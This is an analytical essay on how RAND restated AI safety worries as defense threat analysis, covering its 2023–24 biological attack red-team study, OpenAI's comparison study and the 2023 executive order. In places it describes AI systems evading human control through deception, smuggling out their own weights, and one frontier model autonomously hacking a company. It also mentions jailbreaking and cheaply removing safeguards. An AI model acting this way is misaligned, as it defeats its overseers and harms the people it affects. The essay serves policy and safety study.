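# How RAND restated AI safety concerns as threat actors, uplift and attack chains

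## What AI safety researchers feared and how defense analysts describe threats

The RAND Corporation is a nonprofit research organization that began in defense analysis and still advises governments on security. Since 2023 its researchers have published a series of studies on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In much of that work they wrote about AI the way defense officials write about terrorists, spies and hostile states. They named an attacker, listed the attacker's resources, broke the attack into steps and asked how much an AI system would help. Safety researchers had more often described the dangers in terms such as extinction, alignment and control.

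RAND's researchers mostly present their studies as evidence about particular threats, so it is an interpretation to say that they restated the safety researchers' concerns. They do cite those concerns, however. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) gave the public debate over AI as a reason for its experiment and cited the best-known safety statement of 2023 as part of that debate. A RAND report on protecting AI models from theft, by Sella Nevo and colleagues (2024), introduced the risks of AI with the declaration that governments had signed at Bletchley Park. Nevo, who now directs RAND's main AI center, came closest to describing its work as translating between fields when he said in RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) that the center has a key role in bringing the technology, national security and policy communities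 together.

### The worries of 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, distinguished immediate risks, such as malicious use, from the risk that future AIs could threaten human existence. The statement did not specify who might cause extinction, how or when, so it gave officials little to plan against. But it compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war, for which governments already had agencies and budgets.

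Five months later, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a longer text, the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It mainly concerns the "frontier" of AI, meaning models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. The governments distinguished "intentional misuse" from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

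Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, such as when a terrorist asks a chatbot for help with a weapon. Stealing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that hold its abilities, can make misuse easier because whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million, while Nevo and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to run a copied model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. By their count, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked and could not be recovered.

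Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, which can happen without anyone meaning harm. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), describes loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. A model can be misaligned without loss of control if its developers notice in time and can still correct it or shut it down.

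RAND was aware of these last two worries. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a *Science* paper that RAND carries in its series of externally published work, warns of both malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems. It criticizes existing governance efforts because they "barely address autonomous systems".

### RAND and its government readers

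Project RAND began just after the Second World War inside the Douglas Aircraft Company, to connect military planning with research. It became independent in 1948 with one client, the US Air Force. RAND credits its early work, a 1954 study of air bases, with moving the United States from planning to strike first toward being able to strike back after an attack. In 1972, after the massacres at the Munich Olympics and Lydda Airport, its researchers began studying international terrorism and built a database to spot trends in terrorists' tactics and targets. Both kinds of adversary, rich hostile states and small violent groups, reappear in RAND's AI studies.

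RAND now works for US agencies, allied governments, foundations and companies. It also operates four federally funded research and development centers, which do research for the US government. RAND says that requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine its topics, although donors support much of its AI research.

RAND's audience for this work includes government officials in the United States and Europe. The Department of Homeland Security sponsored an assessment in which RAND (2024) examined AI alongside asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes, partly to inform the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, testified before a Senate Armed Services subcommittee in March 2025. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes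 sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each of which put 15 to 20 senior officials in the role of Cabinet members facing a simulated AI crisis.

Several units did the work, most of them within the RAND Global and Emerging Risks division. The Meselson Center, which focused on biological threats and emerging technologies, produced the report on model weights. The Technology and Security Policy Center studied how technologies with both civilian and military uses change global competition and threats, and its director oversaw the portfolio that included the biological experiment. On October 1, 2025, RAND merged the two centers into the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), which Nevo directs. RAND lists AI security, computing power and the overlap between AI and biology among CAST's subjects. RAND Europe, founded in 1992 and with offices in Cambridge and Brussels, ran the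 European exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

### The questions a defense analyst asks

Analysts usually begin a threat assessment with the threat actor, the person, group or state that might carry out an attack. They describe the actor by its aims and resources, and they separate state actors (governments and their agencies) from non-state actors (terrorists, criminals, companies and individuals). Mouton and colleagues built their scenarios this way, specifying in each one the attacker's strategic aims and available resources, the place and the population under attack. The attackers ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company.

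An attacker's resources determine which attacks are realistic. Nevo and colleagues rank cyber operations by the resources behind them, using five operational capacity categories that range from amateur attempts (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). Five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe the protection that RAND judges necessary to stop operations in each category.

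An attack chain, sometimes called a "kill chain", is the sequence of steps an attacker must complete. A burglar has to learn when a house is empty, get past the lock, find something worth taking, leave unseen and sell the goods. An attack vector is one way of advancing toward a target. A burglar might force a window or use a borrowed key, while someone stealing model weights might bribe an employee or exploit a software flaw.

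Analysts care about the whole chain because how much a tool helps with one step depends on the other steps. Suppose each of the burglar's five steps succeeds half the time, independently of the others. The burglary then succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. A tool that raises the chance of beating the lock from 50 to 90 percent raises the total only to about 6 percent. If the burglar can't find a buyer, the chance of completing the chain is zero, however good the tool is.

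Uplift is the improvement in an actor's performance that comes from access to AI. Someone who has never repaired a washing machine might need ten hours alone and six with a chatbot, so the chatbot's uplift is four hours. But if a free video would have saved the same four hours, the chatbot adds nothing to what was already available. Analysts make the same comparison when they discuss marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond what existing tools, such as internet search, already allow. Mouton and colleagues used this baseline when they defined a "meaningful operational advantage" as useful information that an attacker could not otherwise readily get.

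People may also have information without the ability to use it. Tacit knowledge is skill gained by practice that is hard to put into words, like a baker's sense of when dough has had enough kneading. One of the main disputes over biological risk is how far an AI system can substitute for this knowledge. One way to check claims about this is a red-team exercise, in which people play the attacker to test a threat or a defense.

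Defenders also use the terms attribution and insider risk. Attribution means working out who is responsible for an attack, and governments need it before they can punish or deter anyone. Insider risk is the danger that someone with authorized access will harm the organization that granted it. For example, a bank clerk might use the bank's keys to rob the vault.

### Safety worries as analysts' questions

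The four worries of 2023 go into this form with very different ease.

| Worry | How an analyst might ask about it | Who the attacker is |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Which actors could complete an attack with the model that they could not complete with a search engine, and which step gets easier? | The person using the model |
| Theft of model weights | Which states or criminal groups could copy the weights, by which attack vectors, and what protection would stop them? | An outsider, or an employee with access |
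| Loss of control | What access and abilities would an AI need to escape oversight, and who would notice in time to respond? | Perhaps the AI, perhaps nobody |
| Misalignment | What is the model aiming at, and would it act against its developers if it could? | Nobody apart from the model |

Misuse and theft can be described as threats with almost no adjustment, because each has a human attacker and an object the attacker wants to use or take. Misalignment is the hardest of the four to describe this way, because the usual questions assume an attacker separate from the tool. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, sorts risks by "which actor, if any, has bad intent", on the ground that defenses against bad human actors differ greatly from defenses against bad AI actors. The company starts with testing whether a model has the capability to cause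 harm when it addresses misuse, and with good oversight of the model when it addresses misalignment. The categories can also overlap, as in the paper's example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights.

The difficulty is clearest with uplift, which researchers measure by subtracting an actor's performance without AI from the same actor's performance with it. If the AI is itself the source of the harm, removing it also removes the actor, so there is no baseline. Aims are nearly as hard to assess. Analysts can infer a terrorist group's aims from its statements and past attacks, but a misaligned model's aims are by definition ones that its makers did not intend and may not have noticed. The model's owner may also have supplied its resources, in the form of computing power, passwords and permission to act.

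The question about steps carries over best, and RAND's work on extinction is a good example. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, described the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team of three examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change as possible means, and asked whether an AI could wipe out humanity, leaving aside whether it would try. They concluded that it would be very hard, though not impossible. An AI would need to acquire extinction as an objective, gain control of key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep going without human support. The first requirement is the misalignment problem, which the team treated as a condition without estimating its likelihood, although Vermeer granted that someone might unintentionally create an AI with all four capabilities.

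The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the means of extinction hardly matter once people have lost control, since an AI in power could direct some people against others and would have no reason to hurry. This is a valid objection to counting obstacles tool by tool, but it assumes an AI is already in power, and Vermeer's list is largely about how hard it would be for an AI to gain that power.

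Another solution is to count the AI itself as an actor. In his Senate testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) warned that artificial general intelligence, a still hypothetical AI with human-level ability across most tasks, might become a "malicious mentor" to people who want weapons. He separately listed the possibility that it could become "an independent actor on the global stage". That wording lets officials put the problem in a familiar category, but it doesn't explain how they would learn what such an actor wants.

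Somani and colleagues found that governments lacked a common framework for analyzing loss of control. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) made a similar criticism, although the term was by then in California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Like RAND, the Institute for Security and Technology has used security vocabulary to address this problem. In its *Q&A* on a loss-of-control "warning shot", researchers described the danger as having been "a diffuse, abstract risk" and proposed tracking it with indications and warning, a method that intelligence agencies use to spot threats early.

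Discussion of AI threats still tends to turn to human attackers, even when an incident involved none. Asked in his July 2026 interview about the dangers of the coming year, Nevo named cyberattacks as the most imminent risk, "even if it's not the worst-case scenario". He mentioned that a frontier model had autonomously hacked an outside company that same week to achieve its goals. In his next sentence, he turned to what would happen once cybercriminals had such capabilities.

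## The 2023–2024 red-team study of AI and biological attack planning

In 2023, people feared that a chatbot could help someone plan a biological attack. Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND tested this by asking teams of researchers to plan a hypothetical attack and letting only some teams use AI. They published an interim report in October 2023 and their results in January 2024. Plans written with AI scored an average of 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale than plans written without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not usefully help plan such an attack.

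Earlier evidence consisted largely of worrying answers testers had obtained from chatbots. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 exercise by Emily Soice and others in which three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. Soice's team concluded that such models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible. But no group attempted the same work with only a search engine, so the exercise couldn't show how much more the chatbots had helped.

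### The interim report and the final one

RAND published its interim report before it had comparison results. In the abstract, which Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat* reproduces from RAND's website, the researchers wrote that the kinds of attacks that once failed for lack of information "might succeed" if AI tools could supply it. According to the wiki's summary, the models gave no explicit instructions for making a weapon but did give guidance that could help someone plan an attack. The researchers left the operational impact of this guidance to future research.

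The final report includes conversations matching two that the wiki describes, about plague and botulinum toxin. Mouton and colleagues call these outputs "unfortunate". They reserve "harmful" for outputs that could substantially amplify the risk from a malicious actor, and they found none, because similar material was already on public health websites or in academic journals.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, contends in *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson* (2024) that the final report "essentially reverses the tone" of the first, and uses this to argue against regulating AI early. The tone did change, but the findings don't contradict each other, because in October the researchers described what the models had written, and in January they reported whether teams with a model had produced better plans.

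### How the exercise worked

All four scenarios had non-state attackers. Mouton and colleagues formed 12 "red cells" of three people and assigned three cells to each scenario. In each scenario, one cell could use only the internet. The other two could also use a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots. One had a model that the researchers called LLM A, and the other had LLM B. The researchers withheld the models' names so that readers would not judge particular products by single examples.

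The researchers suggested that each red cell include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models. Each cell had seven weeks to write its plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it, for a maximum of 240 hours in a team of three. The researchers barred all cells from using the dark web, printed material and non-English sources. They also gave every cell an introduction to AI assistants, which included advice on "jailbreaking", or phrasing requests so that a model answers questions it would normally refuse.

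The researchers chose at random which red cells got an AI model. If the teams had chosen for themselves, the keenest might all have picked AI, and their scores would have reflected their keenness as well as the effect of the model. Random assignment prevents this, but with only 12 small teams, the stronger ones could still have ended up mostly in one group by chance.

Three extra cells, all with access to a model, worked on the third scenario. Two "crimson cells" had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. A "black cell" was highly experienced with language models but had no background in biology or operations. The researchers added this cell after seeing that the red cells struggled to get useful help. In total, 45 people took part, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm that also helped design the exercise.

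Eight experts, four on biology and four on security, judged the plans. Two worked for RAND and two for Gryphon. They followed the Delphi method, a way of pooling expert judgment that RAND had described in a 1969 memorandum. Each expert first scored the plans alone, and then the group met for two days. For each plan, the expert who had given the lowest score explained why, followed by the expert who had given the highest. The others then added what was missing. After the meeting, everyone submitted final scores.

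### The viability score

The biologists scored each plan's biological feasibility and the security experts scored its operational feasibility, both from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Scores from 1 to 3 counted as "untenable", from 4 to 6 as "problematic" and from 7 to 9 as "satisfactory".

Mouton and colleagues then combined the two scores into a viability score, using the geometric mean:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

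In the third scenario, for example, the red cell with LLM A received 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations. Its viability score was the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), which is 2.37. An ordinary average would have been 2.88. The geometric mean is lower because it penalizes imbalance, which suits an attack chain, where strength at one step doesn't make up for failure at another. The internet-only cell in the same scenario scored lower for operations, at 3.00, but much higher for biology, at 4.25, which gave it a viability score of 3.57.

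The experts judged the biological part of the LLM A cell's plan thin and some of its details confusing or wrong. The cell had built its operations on those mistaken assumptions. If the researchers had scored only operations, its score would have looked like evidence that AI helps.

### What the judges found

The viability scores of the 12 red cells were as follows.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
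|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight cells with a model averaged 3.30 and the four without averaged 3.52, a difference of −0.22. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if access to a model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if that figure is below 5 percent. The differences for the two models taken separately, +0.12 for LLM A and −0.56 for LLM B, were not significant either.

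No plan was satisfactory. The best and worst red-cell plans both came from teams with a model. An average can hide a single very good plan, which is the case a government would worry about most.

The largest gain was in operations, where the LLM A cells averaged 3.94 and the internet-only cells 3.06. That difference of 0.88 had a p-value of 0.14, and the chat logs contained no conclusive evidence that the model was responsible. In biology, the LLM A cells scored 0.50 lower than the internet-only cells.

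With so few teams, one unusual team can change the result. The internet-only cell in the fourth scenario spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and Mouton and colleagues suspected that it had underperformed. Excluding that scenario changes the average difference from −0.22 to about −0.6 (author's calculation), so a weak control team may have made the models look more helpful than they were.

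The teams' accounts help explain the scores. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. One team said the model "just saves time" and had nothing that wasn't in the literature. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to check what it told them. The LLM B cell in the first scenario was pleased with the help it got but received the lowest score of any red cell, which suggests that attackers' confidence in a tool is a poor guide to whether it has helped them.

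The differences between kinds of team were larger than the difference AI made. The two crimson cells scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest of all 15. (The second cell's printed component scores, 3.00 and 1.25, would give 1.94, but the ranking would be the same.) The black cell scored highest, at 5.24. The researchers attributed its biology score to diligent reading of published academic research, which they called a more reliable and perhaps more concerning resource than the models. The cell's members had not relied on their jailbreaking skills.

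The black cell's first place is also uncertain. The cell started and finished late, so only four experts scored its plan, and they did so without the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The same reduction would put the black cell at about 4.7, still the best score in its scenario but below the 5.11 that a red cell received in the second scenario.

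The crimson cells' results also don't show whether AI helps beginners, because no crimson cell worked with the internet alone. They might have done even worse without a model, or no differently. The comparison between beginners with and without a model was the one that mattered to governments worried that AI will let unskilled people do what only experts could do before.

### Why a null result is not evidence of no effect

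A small experiment can miss a small but real effect. Mouton and colleagues stated that theirs could have detected a change of about 1.0 in the viability score, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large.

The researchers gave no confidence interval for the difference, but their figures allow a rough one (author's calculation, not RAND's). They reported a t-value of −0.49, which is the difference divided by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary if other teams repeated the exercise. Dividing −0.22 by −0.49 gives a standard error of about 0.45. With so few teams, a 95 percent interval extends about 2.2 standard errors, or 1.0 point, in each direction, so it runs from about −1.2 to +0.8.

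The scores are thus compatible with the models having made plans more than a point worse or 0.8 points better. A gain of 0.8 would have lifted the average plan from 3.52 to 4.32, past the point where the scale's label changes from "untenable" to "problematic". The experiment makes a very large benefit unlikely, since a gain of two points lies well outside the interval, but it can't distinguish a modest benefit from none.

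The same arithmetic suggests that ten times as many teams would not have been enough. For a difference of 0.22 to be significant, the standard error would have to fall from 0.45 to about 0.11. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, that would take roughly 16 times as many teams, or nearly 200 (author's calculation). Few organizations could run a study that large, with three people and up to 240 hours per team.

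Mouton and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". But elsewhere they wrote that they had not measured how far attack planning lies beyond the models' abilities, "only that it does", which a null result from 12 teams cannot establish.

The RAND researchers also cited the Global Terrorism Database, in which they counted 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over the past 50 years. They printed the share as 0.0001 percent, but the correct figure is 0.017 percent, or about one attack in 5,800. Biological attacks are still very rare, and those in the database killed an average of 0.25 people. This is good evidence that such attacks have been hard to carry out. But nearly all of those attackers had no AI, so their failures don't show how much difference it would have made.

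### OpenAI's larger experiment

A week after RAND released its results, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a study with more participants and a different design. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people at student level. Half of each group used only the internet, while the other half could also use GPT-4. Participants worked alone, in sessions of up to five hours, on five research tasks. Graders marked the answers against a rubric without knowing who had used the model.

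On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it. The gain for students was 0.25 points. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students, though OpenAI noted that this might partly reflect the length of the model's answers. The company described the uplift as mild and said none of the differences were statistically significant.

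That last finding depended on how OpenAI corrected for running multiple tests. It ran a separate test for each combination of measure, task and group, and the more tests researchers run, the more likely it is that one will look significant by chance. With ten independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40 percent. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the ten would need a p-value below 0.005. OpenAI applied this correction, and no difference was statistically significant. In a footnote, the company acknowledged that the accuracy difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction.

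The correction is standard practice, but it guards against false positives, and missing a real danger is the more serious error in a safety test. OpenAI itself wrote that false negatives may be much worse than false positives when the purpose is to give warning. So the study is better read as weak evidence of some uplift than as evidence of none.

The study's design doesn't support the conclusion that experts gain more from AI than beginners do, because the two groups used different models. OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. A simple text search found refusals in about 10 percent of the students' conversations and 1 percent of the experts'.

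OpenAI suggested that its unrestricted model, larger sample, different scoring and shorter, individual tasks might explain why its conclusion differed from RAND's. The two results are closer than they look because, although the scales differ, a modest gain like the one OpenAI measured falls within or near the range that RAND's experiment could not exclude.

### Measuring marginal risk against the internet

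Both experiments measured marginal risk by comparing the average score of an internet-only group with that of a group that also had AI. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to models whose weights anyone can download, using both web search and closed models as baselines. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most past studies had not measured marginal risk clearly.

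OpenAI found that online resources contained more dangerous material than it had expected. If a model adds little risk because so much of this material is already public, that is reassuring about the model, but the existing risk can still be high.

Peppin and colleagues pointed out that no team in RAND's exercise had a model but no internet access, so the scores don't measure how well a model performs by itself. This matters little for marginal risk, since any real attacker with a chatbot is likely to have a browser too. Their more troubling observation is that Gryphon Scientific had a part in three of the four studies they compared, so the apparent agreement among the studies rests partly on one firm's methods.

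The baseline is also hard to keep fixed. OpenAI had to tell its internet-only group that using any generative AI would disqualify them, including the AI features that search engines had begun to add. As those features spread, fewer people use the internet without AI. If researchers instead compare each new model with the tools available at the time, they can miss gains that build up slowly, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the "boiling frog" problem. Suppose that each of five successive models improves attack plans by 0.3 points over the one before. An experiment like RAND's would probably miss each step, though it could have detected the combined gain of 1.5 points.

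A 2026 trial applied the same kind of comparison to less skilled cyberattackers. RAND's exercise could not test what an AI might do without human attackers, because all of its cells consisted of them.

### What officials heard

On the day it released the final report, RAND summarized it for policy readers in a newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), which describes existing models as "not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". The newsletter notes that research should continue as the technology develops, but it mentions neither the small sample nor the refusals. Mouton was more cautious: the news site DailyAI quoted him as saying that later models might close the knowledge gap even though "today's LLMs" had not.

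The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress had set up, reached a similar conclusion about the models of the time in its white paper *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), published that same month. The paper advises policymakers that language models "do not significantly increase the risk" of someone creating a bioweapon, because they offer nothing beyond what is on the internet.

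In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published a report on AI models with downloadable weights. It told readers to consider the models' marginal risks, meaning the risks they add to those that already exist. Its chapter on weapons and cyberattacks, *Public Safety*, cites the RAND study several times and states that no current model offered uplift over open sources on the internet. The chapter also calls for more research and warns that future models might be different. NTIA thus adopted the study's comparison with internet access as well as its finding, and officials could now judge an alarming demonstration against what a person with a search engine would have achieved.

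Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected to RAND's public statement that the models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by terrorists or other non-state attackers. He argued that the statement might overstate the results because the exercise had tested only whether teams could write a plan. He made the same complaint about OpenAI, which had tested access to information but not the creation of a threat.

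He is right that the statement went further than the evidence, but the untested steps could make a model matter less as well as more. Better plans would add little to the danger if laboratory work is the main obstacle, but if a model could help with that work, a test of planning would not detect it. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they had not examined how an attack would be carried out, which they expected to be harder than planning it.

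Walsh also observed that the same differences could have been statistically significant with more participants. This is true of both studies, but a larger OpenAI study would have shown that AI helps, while the same gap of −0.22 in a much larger RAND study would have meant that the models made plans worse.

Walsh also criticized RAND for not naming its models, because readers can't tell which kinds of model the finding covers or repeat the test with the same ones. He argued that a single number also hides why a plan failed, which could help defenders decide where to act. In OpenAI's scoring, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone who knew nearly everything could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. Walsh added that companies that pay for tests of their own models have a conflict of interest, while nonprofits such as RAND may not get access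 to unreleased or unrestricted versions.

The most important limit of RAND's finding is that its teams used models with their safeguards on, so the exercise tested the models and their refusals together. Mouton and colleagues noted that they had not examined models without guardrails or models retrained for a particular purpose. The result therefore provides little evidence about what an attacker could do with downloaded or stolen weights. NTIA cited research in which removing the safeguards from one of Meta's Llama 2 models cost less than $200.

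The finding describes two unnamed models from the summer of 2023 and is not evidence about the models of 2026. OpenAI has since classified its ChatGPT Agent as having "High capability" in biology, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. RAND itself has published the opposite conclusion about newer models in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025).

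## The 2023 US executive order on AI and the dispute over RAND's part in it

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, the same month RAND published its interim report on AI and biological attacks. The order directed federal agencies on far more than security. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists eight principles, including support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. The defense analyst's way of describing threats appears mostly in Section 4, on safety and security, which RAND staff reportedly helped to write.

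### The definition of a dangerous model

Much of Section 4 concerns "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as models with broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to perform that well. The definition gives three examples of such tasks:

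- substantially "lowering the barrier of entry" for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation

The weapons example describes uplift much as a defense analyst would. It includes an actor, the non-expert, and implies a baseline, since a barrier has to be lower than it was before. The cyber example also describes help to an attacker, but it is less specific. The attacker could be a beginner or a state's best hackers, and the description would equally fit a model that did the hacking by itself.

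On the most natural reading, evasion of human control means that the model itself deceives the people who are supposed to supervise it, so it is not uplift. The order still lists evasion with the other two as a task that a model might perform well. This let officials ask about loss of control without first settling whether any model would try to escape oversight. But misalignment concerns a model's inclination to deceive its developers, which a test of ability can't measure.

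A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses. RAND's biology exercise tested models with their safeguards on, so a model could have given RAND's teams no measurable help and still counted as dangerous under the order.

### What companies had to report

Biden based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or intended to. They had to describe their training plans, state who owned and held the model weights, and list the physical and digital measures protecting them. The order set no standard for how much protection was enough, so a company with poor security could comply by describing it. RAND's report on model weights proposed such a standard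 the following year.

Companies also had to report the results of "red-teaming", which in the order means attacking the model itself to find flaws such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, undesirable behavior and potential for misuse. The teams in RAND's biology exercise had instead played attackers who used a model as a tool.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on four topics. The first was how far a model lowered the barrier to biological weapons for "non-state actors". That phrase was the order's clearest use of threat-actor language. The other topics were finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software tools to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility of self-replication.

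The interim list was narrower than the definition, leaving out deception and chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Self-replication was the listed topic closest to loss of control, because a model that can copy itself may be hard to shut down. A company that had run no tests on the listed topics had no results to report.

The definition depended on what a model could do, which nobody can measure before training, so the order used computing power as a provisional trigger. The duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners also had to report computing clusters with fast internal networking and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations (author's calculation).

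President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, a copy of part of the US Code. Eleven days later, the Federal Register (2025) published a new order requiring presidential advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old one. The idea of government testing returned in a 2026 order by Trump. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, that order gives the government up to 30 days to test models before their broad release, mainly for cyber capabilities. A passage quoted in Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) makes the government's access subject to "insider-risk" requirements, a term from the same security vocabulary.

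### RAND's recommendations and the order's text

In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in drafting Biden's order. Senator Ted Cruz, who opposed the order, later summarized the findings in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, on behalf of the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), where he was the senior Republican. He wrote that Politico had found that a RAND senior information scientist and colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked on Section 4 in particular. Cruz added that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before the signing, and that a RAND spokesperson had later described it as initial recommendations for some provisions.

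DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, as saying that RAND exists to conduct research and share it. An AI researcher told Politico that RAND had gone from a "technical assistance operation" to an "influence operation" by proposing key provisions instead of helping the administration carry out its own priorities. Liberty Nation, a conservative news site, repeated the charge. RAND and its critics agreed that it had contributed to the order, but disagreed about how much and in what role.

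Cruz went further and wrote that the order "captures all six" recommendations made to Congress by Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND who had earlier worked on technology and security in the White House. Alstott (2023) presented them to a Senate subcommittee in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* on September 19, six weeks before Biden signed the order.

| What Alstott recommended | Closest provision in Section 4 |
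|---|---|
| Report large computing clusters, secure them, and identify anyone who runs a very large computation on them | Companies report clusters; planned rules on identifying customers cover foreign ones |
| Require developers of models above 10²⁶ operations to prevent theft and leaks | Developers report what protection they have; the threshold is the same |
| Require independent safety assessments, and allow unsafe models to be held back | Developers report their own red-team results; no power to hold a model back |
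| Create a safe harbor for sharing safety problems | None |
| Require sellers of gene synthesis services and machines to know their customers | A framework encourages customer screening; federally funded researchers must buy from sellers that follow it |
| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length | The same framework encourages screening; no length given |

Five of the six recommendations have a counterpart in Section 4 of the order, but each counterpart is weaker than what Alstott asked for, so Cruz overstated the match. The gaps don't prove that the White House disagreed with RAND, because a general power to hold back models would probably have needed an act of Congress.

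The shared figure of 10²⁶ operations is good evidence of a link, since two groups working separately probably wouldn't choose the same threshold. It doesn't show who had the idea first. If RAND was already exchanging drafts with the White House in September, Alstott may have been describing proposals that both sides knew. Shared terms such as "non-state actors" and "red team" are much weaker evidence, because defense officials had used them for decades. Alstott's testimony has nothing about models deceiving their overseers, so it can't be the source of that part of the definition, although RAND's unpublished drafts could be.

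Alstott told the senators that existing models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks" that would cause pandemics. Four months later, RAND's final biology report found no significant uplift. Both statements can be true, because a model can assist an attacker without providing uplift. But both the warning and the order came before RAND had published any comparison of models with the internet.

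### Open Philanthropy's money and the letter to NIST

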